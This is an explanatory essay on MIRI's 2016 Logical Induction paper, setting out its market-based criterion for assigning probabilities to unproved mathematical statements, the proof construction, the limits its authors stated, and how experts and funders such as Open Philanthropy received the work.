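# How outside experts received MIRI's 2016 logical induction paper

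## MIRI, its critics and the problem of uncertainty about mathematics

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, is a paper in mathematical logic and theoretical computer science. It describes a procedure that a computer could in principle use to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. All five authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that did mathematical research on the safety of advanced AI. In its *2016 in review* (2017), MIRI called the work possibly its most significant technical result so far.

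Donors and researchers had been arguing about MIRI since at least 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, who later ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a critique of it. This gave outsiders a second reason to read the paper, because experts could at last check a finished piece of MIRI's mathematics.

### A research group that outsiders found hard to judge

MIRI started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years it mostly wrote for the public about the dangers of advanced AI and co-hosted a conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it turned to technical research and renamed itself MIRI. This history comes from Open Philanthropy (later renamed Coefficient Giving), which published a long assessment of MIRI in 2016 and put the institute's budget at about $2 million a year. MIRI had three researchers at the start of 2015, six at the end of that year and seven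 in March 2017.

Until 2016 MIRI's researchers worked mainly on agent foundations, a program on the basic theory of how AI systems reason and make decisions. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out the program. The part with the most open problems, highly reliable agent design, aims at complete, principled descriptions of good reasoning and decision-making. Its four topics are how a system should handle uncertainty about logic and mathematics, how it should model a world that contains it, how it should choose between actions, and how it can reason about systems smarter than itself. In August 2016 MIRI planned to give about half of its effort to a newer agenda closer to machine learning (MIRI, 2016).

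MIRI had few of the usual signs of academic quality. In *Assessing our past and potential impact* (2015), it counted seven peer-reviewed papers since early 2014 and acknowledged that it had self-published many of its results. Reviewers had more than once rejected a paper, commenting that the results were interesting but the AI motivation was too strange. Tristan Tager, a mathematics graduate student whose questions MIRI was answering, had warned that people who knew academia would distrust the self-publishing. MIRI advised donors who wanted a detailed independent assessment to wait a bit for academics to respond.

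Six months later, Wiblin (2016) made the complaint from a donor's perspective. In *Let's conduct a survey on the quality of MIRI's implementation*, he wrote that giving to MIRI was "partly an act of faith" for people without the technical expertise, and proposed that someone survey ten to twenty well-placed people. One commenter objected that most computer science professors had probably never heard of MIRI, and that those who knew its work well enough to judge it would tend to be those who already liked its ideas. The same worry applies to nearly every favorable opinion of *Logical Induction*.

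A member of MIRI's staff replied that such a survey would yield little evidence because the research fitted no academic niche, so the papers would look odd to academics whether the team was doing well or badly. This answer alone would put MIRI beyond criticism, but the staff member also named results that would count as real progress, and added that people who found MIRI's approach unconvincing often predicted that some of its targets were out of reach. The first result on the list was a satisfactory algorithm for reasoning under logical uncertainty, and MIRI published a candidate seven months later.

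### What is the probability that a digit of pi is 7?

The mathematician Qiaochu Yuan opened a blog post about the paper, *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), with the example of the 10^100th digit of pi. Most people would put the probability that this digit is a 7 at about one in ten, as Yuan does. The digit is not random, since a long enough calculation would reveal it, but nobody has the computing power to finish that calculation. In 2016 nobody had proved that the ten digits appear equally often in pi in the long run either, so even the figure of one in ten was based on how the digits computed so far looked.

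Garrabrant and colleagues contrast this with uncertainty about a coin tossed out of sight. Finding out how the coin landed requires looking at it, whereas only thinking helps with the digit. They use the term "logical uncertainty" for cases like the digit, where a statement's truth follows from what one already accepts but one has not had the means to work it out.

Ordinary probability theory, applied to mathematical statements in the obvious way, cannot express the answer "one in ten". Write P(A) for the probability of a statement A. In Yuan's version of the definition, an assignment of probabilities is coherent if it meets three conditions:

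- P(A) = 1 when A is trivially true.
- Equivalent statements have the same probability.
- P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B), for any A and B.

If A logically implies B, then "A and B" is equivalent to A, and the third condition gives P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A). So B must be at least as probable as A. Now let B be the claim that the digit is a 7. If B is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic by a proof that writes out the calculation. Let A be the axioms which that proof uses. Anyone who is certain of A must be certain of B. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning applies to "not B", and B gets probability 0. Coherence therefore requires a reasoner who is certain of the axioms to give B probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a perfect Bayesian (someone who handles all uncertainty by the rules of probability) must be at least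 as sure of a true claim about a remote digit of pi as they are that 1 + 1 = 2.

The unrealistic assumption here is logical omniscience, which means that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A coherent reasoner can still be unsure of statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Yuan cites a theorem, probably due to the logician Haim Gaifman, that a coherent assignment of probabilities amounts to a probability distribution over all the mathematical structures in which the axioms hold. A provable statement is true in all of those structures, so its probability is 1. A coherent reasoner can therefore learn by adopting a new axiom, but it can't learn the way mathematicians mostly do, by thinking for longer.

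In *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, MIRI had written that the axioms of probability force every deducible statement to have probability 0 or 1. An anonymous reviewer for Open Philanthropy objected that this is true only of coherent distributions. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director and a co-author of the logical induction paper, granted the point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). But he added that a distribution that labels one variable "A" and another "not A" without connecting them is no help in reasoning about A. Some part of coherence therefore has to be relaxed, and the difficulty is choosing which part.

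The statistician I. J. Good had recognized the problem by 1950, and several later writers proposed suspending the rule that B must be at least as probable as A until somebody has proved that A implies B. This removes the absurdity but doesn't settle which probabilities to assign in the meantime, which a useful theory would have to do. A sensible person gives "the digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%, based on how often 7 has come up so far. The same person sees that "it is a 7" and "it is an 8" exclude each other, and keeps the sum of the two probabilities at or below 100%. By the spring of 2016 MIRI had one method for learning frequencies and another for respecting logical relations, but could not get a single algorithm to do both.

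### Dutch books

The classic argument for coherent probabilities, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in work published in the 1930s, treats a probability as a price. Someone who gives a statement a probability of 0.51 should be willing to pay 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a person who assigns 0.51 to both a statement and its negation. A bookmaker sells this person both tickets for $1.02. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the person loses two cents whether or not the statement is true. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and an incoherent reasoner is vulnerable to one.

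The sensible answer about pi, a 10% probability that the digit is a 7, fails the same test. Someone who gives that answer will buy or sell, for ten cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. If it is a 7, a bookmaker can buy the ticket from them, and they lose 90 cents. If it isn't, the bookmaker can sell them the ticket, and they lose ten cents. Either way the loss is certain, because arithmetic allows only one value for the digit.

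But a bookmaker would have to know the digit to exploit this, and nobody does. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require only, roughly, that no bettor with limited computing power can win unlimited amounts from the reasoner while risking a limited loss. They present this requirement as a weaker version of the old rule against Dutch books, suited to reasoners who cannot work everything out.

### Why MIRI wanted a theory of limited reasoners

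Soares and Fallenstein did not believe that testing could justify enough confidence in a system smarter than its designers, since the system might find plans nobody had thought to test for. They cited an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a search algorithm was supposed to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. They argued that to trust a far more capable system, designers would need to understand precisely what problem it is meant to solve and why its methods should solve it.

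Soares and Fallenstein used chess as their model for this kind of understanding. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of possible moves. No computer can search the full tree, but anyone who understands the idea knows what a practical chess program is approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the equivalent for reasoning in general, and they thought that logical uncertainty would be a large part of it. An AI system has to deal with logical uncertainty whenever it considers what follows from a plan or what a piece of software will do. MIRI's post of early 2016 gives the example of a program that must choose between two methods of sorting a list. It could find out which is faster by running both, but then it would no longer need to choose. Standard probability theory and game theory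 leave out this kind of uncertainty because both assume logical omniscience.

Soares denied that MIRI expected advanced AI to work by proving theorems. He said that practical systems would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that MIRI used logical sentences because mathematicians already had good tools for handling them. MIRI's program was based on the view that people would probably fail to make an AI system's abstract reasoning reliable unless they understood it in a principled way. Most of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers were not persuaded. They generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks, and thought the work especially unlikely to help if deep learning (the training of large neural networks) led to AI that transformed society within twenty years.

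### Two grants and three questions

MIRI (2016) announced a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy on 6 September 2016, six days before it released *Logical Induction*. The published paper therefore played no part in that decision, although Open Philanthropy had already heard the result presented. After the first grant, a respected machine learning researcher sent Open Philanthropy a very positive review of the logical induction work. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI a further $3.75 million over three years. On 8 November, MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) described this as by far the largest contribution it had received.

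The paper's reception raises three separate questions: whether the theorem is correct and deep, whether it shows that its authors are able, and whether it helps to make AI safe. People who discussed the paper often conflated them, reasoning that because experts admired the paper, MIRI was good, and that its work would therefore make AI safer.

A competent mathematician can determine whether the theorem is correct by reading the proofs. Judging its depth is more a matter of taste, but that doesn't require an opinion about AI either. Yuan was excited by the paper and hoped it might clarify the role of probability in mathematics, for instance in informal arguments for or against hard conjectures.

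Ability is harder to judge from a single paper. A strong theorem is good evidence about the people who proved it, especially Scott Garrabrant, whom MIRI's *New paper* credits with developing the idea. It is weaker evidence about MIRI as an organization. Judging MIRI would also require considering what else its six or seven researchers produced on $2 million a year, and what other people would have done with the same money.

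The difficulty of the mathematics may be a poor guide to its value for safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made this point to Open Philanthropy before its reviewers had read anything. He expected that the techniques people could use in a safe AI would have very simple cores, which would make a reviewer think "I could have thought of that". Soares traced most of the disagreement with Open Philanthropy's advisers to two other questions: how hard it would be to align very capable systems without a principled understanding of their reasoning, and whether basic research could change which kind of advanced AI arrived first. Checking the proofs in *Logical Induction* does not require a view on either question.

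## What the paper proves and how the proof works

*Logical Induction* defines one requirement for a reasoner's probabilities, proves that a computer program can meet it, and derives many other properties from it. Garrabrant and colleagues describe this using a stock market in which every mathematical statement is a stock. They cite earlier work that also treated a betting market as a learning algorithm, but their market covers every sentence of a formal language.

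### A market in mathematical statements

By day n of the market, the reasoner has received a finite list of proved statements, D_n, which only grows. The procedure that produces these lists is called the deductive process. In the paper's standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Another example would be a community of mathematicians who keep adding machine-checked proofs to a database.

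Each day the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for every statement. As in the Dutch book argument, the price of a statement A on day n, written P_n(A), serves as its probability, and a share in A pays $1 if A is true. The reasoner has to buy or sell shares, or fractions of shares, at the posted price.

A trader is a strategy for betting against the reasoner. On a given day it might buy four shares in "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents each and sell one share in Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. Traders face two restrictions:

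- A trader must be efficiently computable. The time it takes to work out its strategy for day n can grow no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n^2 or n^5.
- The size of each order must vary continuously with the prices, so a very small change in a price can't flip a large purchase into a large sale.

Most of the statements that a trader bets on are still unsettled, which makes its gains and losses hard to measure. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore calculate what the trader's cash and shares are worth in every world that is still open on day n. A world labels every statement true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not", and it is open if it makes everything in D_n true. The trader exploits the reasoner if these values, taken over all days and all the worlds open on each day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. This means the trader's possible losses never exceed a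 fixed sum, while its possible winnings grow without limit.

For example, suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 every day and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process lists the statement on day 30, the trader has never had more than about $15 at risk. From then on, every share it holds is worth $1 in every open world, and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

A trader can also profit from statements that will never be proved or disproved. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but prove neither A nor B. A trader who doesn't know which one is true, or what either means, can buy ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process lists "A or B", at least one of the two is true in every open world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

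The logical induction criterion (Definition 3.0.1 in the paper) can now be stated exactly. A sequence of prices satisfies the criterion relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process. In slides for a talk in August 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues wrote it as a condition on every such trader T:

If the lowest possible worth of T is greater than −∞, then the highest possible worth of T is less than +∞.

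A logical inductor is any sequence of prices that meets this criterion. The main result, Theorem 3.6.1, is that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. The criterion allows traders to win money from the reasoner, even a great deal. It only rules out a trader whose winnings are unbounded but whose losses are bounded.

### Why the price of "this digit is a 7" goes to 0.10

Suppose a reasoner prices "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at $0.20 for every n. A trader sells one share a day, each paying $1 if its digit is a 7, and collects $200 over the first 1,000 digits. About 100 of those digits are 7s, so once the deductive process has settled all of them, the trader has paid out about $100 and kept about $100. After 10,000 digits it has kept about $1,000, and its profit grows without limit.

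This is not yet exploitation, because the trader's possible losses may be unbounded. As long as a digit is unsettled, there is an open world in which it is a 7. If the deductive process is slow, the trader may at some point have sold 1,000 shares in unsettled digits. In the world where all of those digits are 7s, it owes $1,000 and has only $200. If the number of these unsettled shares keeps growing, so does the possible loss.

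The trader in the paper's proof (section 6.4) avoids this by never having more than one unsettled share outstanding. It sells a share, waits until the deductive process has settled the digit, then sells another. It makes far fewer sales but still infinitely many, and it gains an average of ten cents on each.

The same reasoning rules out other wrong prices. At 0.11 a seller gains an average of one cent per share, and at 0.05 a buyer gains five cents. If the prices differed from 0.10 by more than some fixed amount infinitely often, one of these traders would make unlimited profits. The prices of a logical inductor must therefore converge to 0.10.

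The example needs a correction, because a trader's computing time on day n is a polynomial in n, which is enough to calculate the nth digit of pi. Traders who did so would push the price to 0 or 1. The paper's careful version instead uses a statement about digit number Ack(n, n) for day n. Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) is far too long to write out. No trader can calculate these digits in time, so traders can only bet on patterns.

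The result also depends on an assumption about pi. The 7s have to make up a tenth of these digits overall and a tenth of every subsequence that an efficient rule could pick out, even a rule that uses the market's prices. If some rule could find digits that were 7s more often than that, a trader using it would profit by buying at 0.10. The paper calls a sequence with no such pattern pseudorandom. It assumes, without trying to prove it, that the digits of pi are pseudorandom.

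The reasoner's probability for each of these statements still ends up at 0 or 1 once the deductive process reaches that digit. The theorem is about the probability it gives while the calculation is out of reach.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

A reasoner with fixed, silly prices clearly loses money. The harder part of the paper is showing that some program avoids such losses against every efficient trader at once. Garrabrant and colleagues construct such a program, called LIA, from three parts. One part sets prices against a single trader, one keeps traders within a budget, and one combines all the traders into a single "trading firm".

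With a single trader, the reasoner must set today's prices so that the trader has nothing to gain. But the trader's orders depend on those prices, so the reasoner has to find prices that already account for the orders they will lead to.

For example, a trader's demand for shares in a single statement might be 0.6 minus the price. At a price of 0.4 it buys 0.2 of a share, and at 0.9 it sells 0.3 of a share. If the reasoner sets the price at 0.6, the trader makes no trade, so it gains nothing whether the statement is true or false.

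To find such a price in general, the paper uses an adjustment rule. It adds the trader's demand to the current price, and if the result falls outside the range from 0 to 1, it takes the nearer end of the range:

new price = price + demand, cut off at 0 and 1

"Logical Induction" notes that it is odd to add a number of shares to a price, but the rule works. The proof needs a price that the rule leaves unchanged, called a fixed point. If the fixed point lies strictly between 0 and 1, the demand there must be zero. In the example, the rule moves a price of 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and a price of 0.9 to 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and it leaves 0.6 unchanged.

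Some traders want to buy at any price. Suppose a trader's demand is 1.5 minus the price, so that it still buys half a share at a price of 1. The adjustment rule raises the price to the cut-off at 1, where the trader pays 50 cents for its half share. It gets the 50 cents back if the statement is true and loses them if the statement is false. Similarly, if a trader always wants to sell, the price falls to 0, and the trader receives nothing for shares on which it may have to pay out. So at a fixed point the trader can't make a profit in any world.

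With many statements, the day's prices form a point in a cube that has one dimension for each statement the trader bets on. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that any continuous rule for moving points within the cube leaves at least one point where it was. This is why traders' orders have to be continuous. If a trader buys one share when the price is below 0.5 and sells one share otherwise, the adjustment rule sends every price below 0.5 to 1 and every other price to 0, so no price stays the same. In a comment on Yuan's post, Oscar Cunningham explained that, under the paper's rules, a bettor who wants to switch sides at 60% has to move gradually from one side to the other over a small interval around 60%.

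Brouwer's theorem shows that a fixed point exists but doesn't give a way to compute it, and the exact prices may be irrational numbers. The program therefore tries one list of rational prices after another until it finds a list at which the trader gains at most 1/2^n dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true. Because the trades are continuous, rational prices close enough to the fixed point also meet this limit, so the search always ends. In total, the trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... dollars, which is $1.

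To handle all traders together, the program must first keep some traders' losses from wiping out others' gains. It gives each trader a budget of b dollars and scales down the trader's orders whenever they could take its losses beyond b in some open world. If the trader's worth in some open world has already fallen to −b, the program stops it altogether. A trader that would have stayed within the budget anyway is unaffected. Nobody can tell in advance how large a budget a trader needs, so the program runs copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, and so on.

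**The trading firm.** The algorithm lists every pair of a computer program and a polynomial time limit, and each pair defines a trader. If the program produces a valid strategy within the limit, that strategy is the trader's order for the day. Otherwise the trader does nothing. Every efficient trader appears on this list. Trader number k joins the firm on day k, and its copy with budget b trades at a scale of 1/2^(k+b). Only finitely many traders are active on any day, and very large budgets make no difference to them, so a computer can calculate the firm's total order.

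These scales limit the firm's total loss to $2, even if every copy of every trader loses its entire budget. If any efficient trader could exploit the reasoner, the firm would exploit it too, because the firm contains a scaled-down copy of that trader and all the others together can lose at most $2.

On each day n, the algorithm works out the trading firm's strategy from the prices of earlier days, then sets that day's prices so that the firm gains at most 1/2^n dollars. The firm can therefore never gain more than $1 in total, so it doesn't exploit the reasoner, and neither does any efficient trader.

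The argument also limits how much each trader can win. Suppose trader 10 needs a budget of only $5. It trades at a scale of 1/2^15, or 1/32,768. The firm never gains more than $1, and the other traders never lose more than $2, so the scaled-down copy can't gain more than $3. At full size, the trader can't win more than 3 × 32,768 dollars, or $98,304. The seller of 7s, earning ten cents a sale, could make nearly a million sales before reaching such a limit. The criterion still holds because $98,304 is finite, but the proof doesn't show how soon the prices will be good.

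The construction also suggests why the prices improve. The firm gains almost nothing overall, so whatever one trader wins, the others must lose. Garrabrant and colleagues write in their slides that the traders "mostly trade with each other". Traders who bet on false patterns use up their budgets, while those who have found a real pattern end up with more to bet.

### What follows from the criterion

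Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that they or earlier writers wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have just two of these, being computable and being hard to exploit. Ten more follow from the criterion. Like the argument about pi, the proofs tend to show that if the property failed, some efficient trader could make unlimited gains from the failure.

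**Convergence and coherence in the limit (4.1.1 and 4.1.2).** The price of every statement settles to a limit. If a price kept falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 cents and sell at 60 cents without ever having more than 40 cents at risk. The limiting prices are also coherent. Coherence in the limit is not new or especially hard to achieve, and *Logical Induction* credits a 2012 algorithm by Abram Demski with the same property. A reasoner could reach probability 1 on every theorem, and only on theorems, by giving every statement probability 0 until a proof of it turned up.

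**Open questions stay open (4.6.2).** The limiting price of A is above 0 if the axioms don't refute A, and below 1 if they don't prove it. If the price of an unrefuted statement sank towards 0, a trader could spend 50 cents on a share when the price reached 0.50, 25 cents on another at 0.25, and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total while owning more and more shares, and there would always be an open world in which every share paid $1. The trader may never collect this money, but it still counts under the criterion.

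**Learning provable patterns before anyone proves them (4.2.1).** This theorem distinguishes logical inductors from a reasoner that only waits for proofs. If an efficient program can write out a sequence of theorems, one for each day, then the probability a logical inductor gives the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, however long the proofs are. The paper gives the example of a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms can't prove this in general. For a particular input n, the only way to prove it may be to run the program, which could take far longer than n days. The probability that the logical inductor gives the statement about input n on day n still approaches 1 as n grows.

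The proofs can be as long as one likes. The slides give a sequence of statements G(n), each equivalent to "there is no proof of G(n) in f(n) or fewer characters", where f is any computable function. If the axioms are consistent, every G(n) is a theorem and its shortest proof has more than f(n) characters. The price of G(n) on day n still tends to 1. The authors compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could only slowly check Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims but came to trust new ones after enough had turned out to be right.

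Theorem 4.4.2 is the general form of the result about pi. If a sequence of statements is pseudorandom and a fraction p of them are true, then the price of the nth statement on day n tends to p. Theorem 4.5.1 covers sets of statements of which exactly one is true, such as the ten statements from "the digit is a 0" to "the digit is a 9". The sum of their prices on day n tends to 1, even if no one can yet tell which statement is true. Because a trader can profit from either kind of mistake, the criterion makes prices both match frequencies and respect logical relations in the limit, which MIRI had been unable to combine.

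**Accurate beliefs about its own beliefs (4.11.1).** The prices come from a computer program, so some mathematical statements are about the prices, and these statements have prices too. One example is "the price of A_n on day n is between 0.6 and 0.7", where the A_n are a sequence of statements that an efficient program can write out. For large n, the reasoner gives this example a probability near 1 on day n if it is true and near 0 if it is false, except when the price of A_n is very close to 0.6 or 0.7.

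Statements about the inductor's own prices could seem to lead to a paradox. For each day n, there is a statement that is true exactly when its own price on that day is below 0.5. If the price is below 0.5, the statement is true and its price should have been high, but if the price is 0.5 or more, the statement is false and its price should have been low. Theorem 4.11.2 shows that the prices of such statements tend to 0.5, and get so close that no efficient trader can tell which side of 0.5 they will fall on. A trader that could react to arbitrarily small price differences would break this balance, which is another reason for the continuity requirement.

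The self-trust theorem (4.12.4) is roughly that the reasoner's current probability for A, conditional on it giving A a probability above 0.95 at some chosen later date, is at least about 0.95. The exact theorem uses a blurred threshold because the sharp version is false for paradoxical statements about the reasoner's own future probabilities. Theorem 4.12.2 rules out predictable changes of mind, since the probability the reasoner gives a statement today tends to equal the one it expects to give later.

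Self-trust was a long-standing difficulty for MIRI's program. Gödel showed that consistent axioms strong enough for arithmetic can't prove their own consistency. A logical inductor working from Peano arithmetic can't become certain of that theory's consistency either, since by Theorem 4.6.2 the limiting probability it assigns to "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is strictly between 0 and 1. But Theorem 4.9.2 shows that, for any computable function f, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to the claim that no proof of up to f(n) characters leads to a contradiction approaches 1 as n grows.

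*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the work, highlights three of these properties: logical inductors outpace the deductive process, place strong trust in their own reasoning, and can learn about the empirical world if they have enough time to compute. The last property comes from Theorem 4.6.5, which shows that, up to a constant factor, the limiting prices give any sequence of observations at least as much probability as Ray Solomonoff's idealized predictor does. That predictor considers every computable pattern in a stream of data and favors the simple ones.

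### Limits that the authors state

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The paper states all of the limits below, including several that readers later raised.

The guarantees hold only in the limit. Each theorem about day n describes what happens as n grows without bound, and none gives a date by which the prices will be reasonable. By Theorem 4.6.1, a logical inductor whose prices are changed on finitely many days is still a logical inductor, so every price on day 23 could be 0.

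A cleverer algorithm can't fully fix this. Proposition 5.5.1 shows that for any logical inductor over a theory that can describe computer programs, no computable function gives a date by which the price of each theorem will be close to 1 and stay there. If such a function existed, one could test whether any statement A is provable by running two searches side by side, one for a proof of A and one for a day after the given date on which the price of A was still too low. If A is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, only the second does, because the price of A stays away from 1 by Theorem 4.6.2. The searches would therefore decide which statements are provable, which no program can do.

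The algorithm is far too slow for practical use. To set one day's prices, it tries one list of possible prices after another and checks each against every combination of truth values for the statements in play. A hundred statements have 2^100 combinations, about 10^30. The paper gives no figure for the running time, which depends on the order in which the algorithm goes through the traders and candidate prices. Restricting the market to traders that run in, for example, time proportional to n^2 would make the algorithm faster, but it would then miss patterns that only slower traders can find.

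"Logical Induction" says that logical inductors were never meant for practical use and should be compared with Solomonoff's predictor, which no computer can run. Solomonoff's basic idea was to consult many predictors, reward the accurate ones and penalize complexity, and widely used methods in statistics and machine learning do much the same. The authors hoped that practical methods for logical uncertainty might be developed from logical induction in a similar way. One could try a narrow subject area, a small collection of fast traders and approximate prices, but as of 2016 no one had done this.

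Nobody can direct the algorithm at a chosen question. Under "desideratum 15" in section 7.4, "Logical Induction" gives the example of someone who wants to know about Goldbach's conjecture and would like the algorithm to use its computing power on statements relevant to it. The algorithm has no mechanism for this and simply works through its growing list of traders. This is a serious gap for the uses MIRI had in mind, since a system choosing between two plans needs an answer about those plans before it acts. The authors suggest that a separate decision-making program might consult a partly trained logical inductor to find out which facts are related to its question, but they describe this idea as purely speculative.

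Section 7.4 leaves open another problem, which matters for decisions. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Now that the theorem has been proved, any conclusion follows by logic alone from its being false. A program that compares its possible actions faces the same difficulty, because it has to work out what would happen if its code produced an output that it never produces. While such a statement is still unrefuted, a logical inductor has to take some account of it, and its conditional probabilities may well be reasonable, but the authors could not prove that they are.

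## The view that the result showed MIRI's technical strength

Finding an algorithm may show mathematical skill even if nobody can use it. The argument that *Logical Induction* shows such skill starts with what earlier writers wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty and how little of it anyone had achieved in a single system.

### One requirement, many properties

Garrabrant and colleagues gathered their list of desirable properties from more than a century of work. Different people had asked for different things:

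- Around 1900, David Hilbert and other mathematicians looked for systems of logic that would justify confidence in their own methods.
- I. J. Good in 1950 and the philosopher Ian Hacking in 1967 proposed weaker forms of coherence for people who have not worked out every logical consequence of their beliefs.
- Rudolf Carnap argued in 1962 against extreme probabilities for claims that nobody has proved or refuted.
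- Jaakko Hintikka, in the same year, wanted a reasoner who knows something to know that she knows it.
- Leonard Savage wanted claims about remote digits of pi to get the probabilities that observed frequencies suggest.
- Hacking, and later Ellery Eells, called for a rule against Dutch books that a reasoner with limited abilities could follow.

The MIRI team aimed only for a computable algorithm that obeys a weakened rule against Dutch books, and the other properties followed as theorems. Ordinary probability theory draws some of its support from a similar fact, since many good properties follow from the single requirement that nobody can make a Dutch book against you. Garrabrant and colleagues take the parallel as evidence that their criterion captures part of what good reasoning about mathematics is.

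The algorithm also handles statements about its own probabilities, which had long caused trouble for formal theories of reasoning. Some logicians model beliefs about beliefs with special symbols for "knows" and "believes". Garrabrant and colleagues instead use ordinary arithmetical statements that describe the reasoner's own program, and avoid paradox by treating beliefs as probabilities.

The derivations of the long list of properties are less surprising than they sound, because the criterion covers every efficient betting strategy and so excludes by definition any fault that an efficient bettor could profit from without limit. Deriving a property then mostly means finding the right bettor. The surprising part is that a program can meet such a broad demand at all. Andrew Critch, one of the five authors, made this point in the slides of Garrabrant and colleagues, writing that an algorithm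 can satisfy "a fairly arbitrary set of inexploitability conditions" with the help of Brouwer's theorem. The slides also compare the new theory with probability theory, which has a short list of axioms, and Critch put three question marks in the matching place for logical uncertainty.

### The test that Soares had set

MIRI's executive director had said in advance what would count as success. On 12 October 2016, a month after the paper came out, MIRI (2016) held a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want their donations and careers to do as much good as possible. Soares recalled that in a similar session a year earlier he had named five open problems, and had said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years:

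- reasoning that is good in the limit under logical uncertainty
- identifying the best available decision, given a model of the world and a measure of how good outcomes are
- learning from observations while being part of the environment
- identifying what a goal refers to in a realistic model of the world
- reasoning about the behavior of smarter reasoners

Soares said that Garrabrant then "promptly developed logical induction", which Soares counted as serious progress on two of the five problems, maybe three. He also recalled saying in February 2016 that he would have lost confidence in MIRI's approach after five years without results of this caliber. In 2015 he had thought such a failure was a real possibility.

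Hitting a target set in advance is better evidence than later praise, but Soares both chose the targets and judged whether MIRI had hit one. His first problem asked only for good reasoning in the limit, so the paper's lack of guarantees for any particular day doesn't count against it on this test. The February remark is also less of a prediction than it looks, because Garrabrant, in his later *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, dates his central insight to that same month and says he told everyone at the MIRI office. The 2015 list doesn't have this problem, although Garrabrant had found a crude algorithm for part of the first item in March of that year.

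The result made Soares more confident in MIRI's mathematical intuitions and in its approach to big, vague problems. It didn't change his strategy much, because he had already based it on the assumption that these were good enough. He called the result mathematically exciting but said that "it isn't that big a result", since it was one step on a path and not a tool for aligning AI systems.

His colleagues saw more significance in the result. In the same session, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen called the framework "a large step forward" and said that it was already producing preliminary insights into decision theory. Researchers could now write down models of agents that use a logical inductor to predict the world, and in some cases these agents learned sensible beliefs about their own actions. Jessica Taylor used the work to explain that MIRI wants researchers who start with a thorny philosophical problem,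 break off parts of it, and turn those parts into mathematics. The researchers on logical uncertainty had done this, producing partial results and impossibility proofs until they could satisfy many requirements at once.

Critch held the strongest version of this view. He had not expected anyone to solve the problem in this way for at least a decade. He concluded that turning philosophical questions into mathematics was more fruitful than he had thought, and that it might also work on decision theory and other problems in AI alignment that had seemed out of reach.

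The strongest form of the claim about MIRI's ability credits the institute with a method that should work again. One success is limited evidence for that. Logical uncertainty already had decades of literature and a set of formal requirements. Soares had himself described the problem as "surprisingly tractable" a month earlier, and decision theory may not be as tractable.

One of MIRI's participants also forecast how machine learning researchers who consider AIXI a useful theory would receive the paper. AIXI is an ideal agent that plans using Solomonoff's predictor, and no computer can run it. The participant gave a 70% chance that, of the researchers in this group who spent a couple of hours on *Logical Induction*, at least 40% would find it at least a third as interesting or useful as AIXI. The participant expected that researchers with no interest in Solomonoff's theory would probably not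 find the paper compelling.

### Why this paper stood out from MIRI's other work

Someone in the session asked how a person with only college-level mathematics should judge MIRI's research. Rob Bensinger of MIRI said he knew of no simple rule and suggested collecting many separate pieces of indirect evidence. The evidence he listed was mixed, and it helps explain why *Logical Induction* mattered so much to MIRI's reputation.

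A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. Jan Leike, Taylor and Benya Fallenstein applied it to a problem in game theory. Players who learn about each other by Bayesian methods need starting beliefs that give some probability to what the others will actually do, a condition known as having a grain of truth. They found a large class of strategies for which this condition holds, and presented the result in 2016 at UAI, a leading AI conference. Soares put the chance that an external reviewer would call the paper good at 40% or more, compared with 8% to 25% for four other MIRI results that Open Philanthropy was sending out for review.

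Löb's theorem concerns what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Critch proved a bounded version, for reasoners that can search only through proofs of limited length. He used it to show that two different programs can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma without being exploitable.

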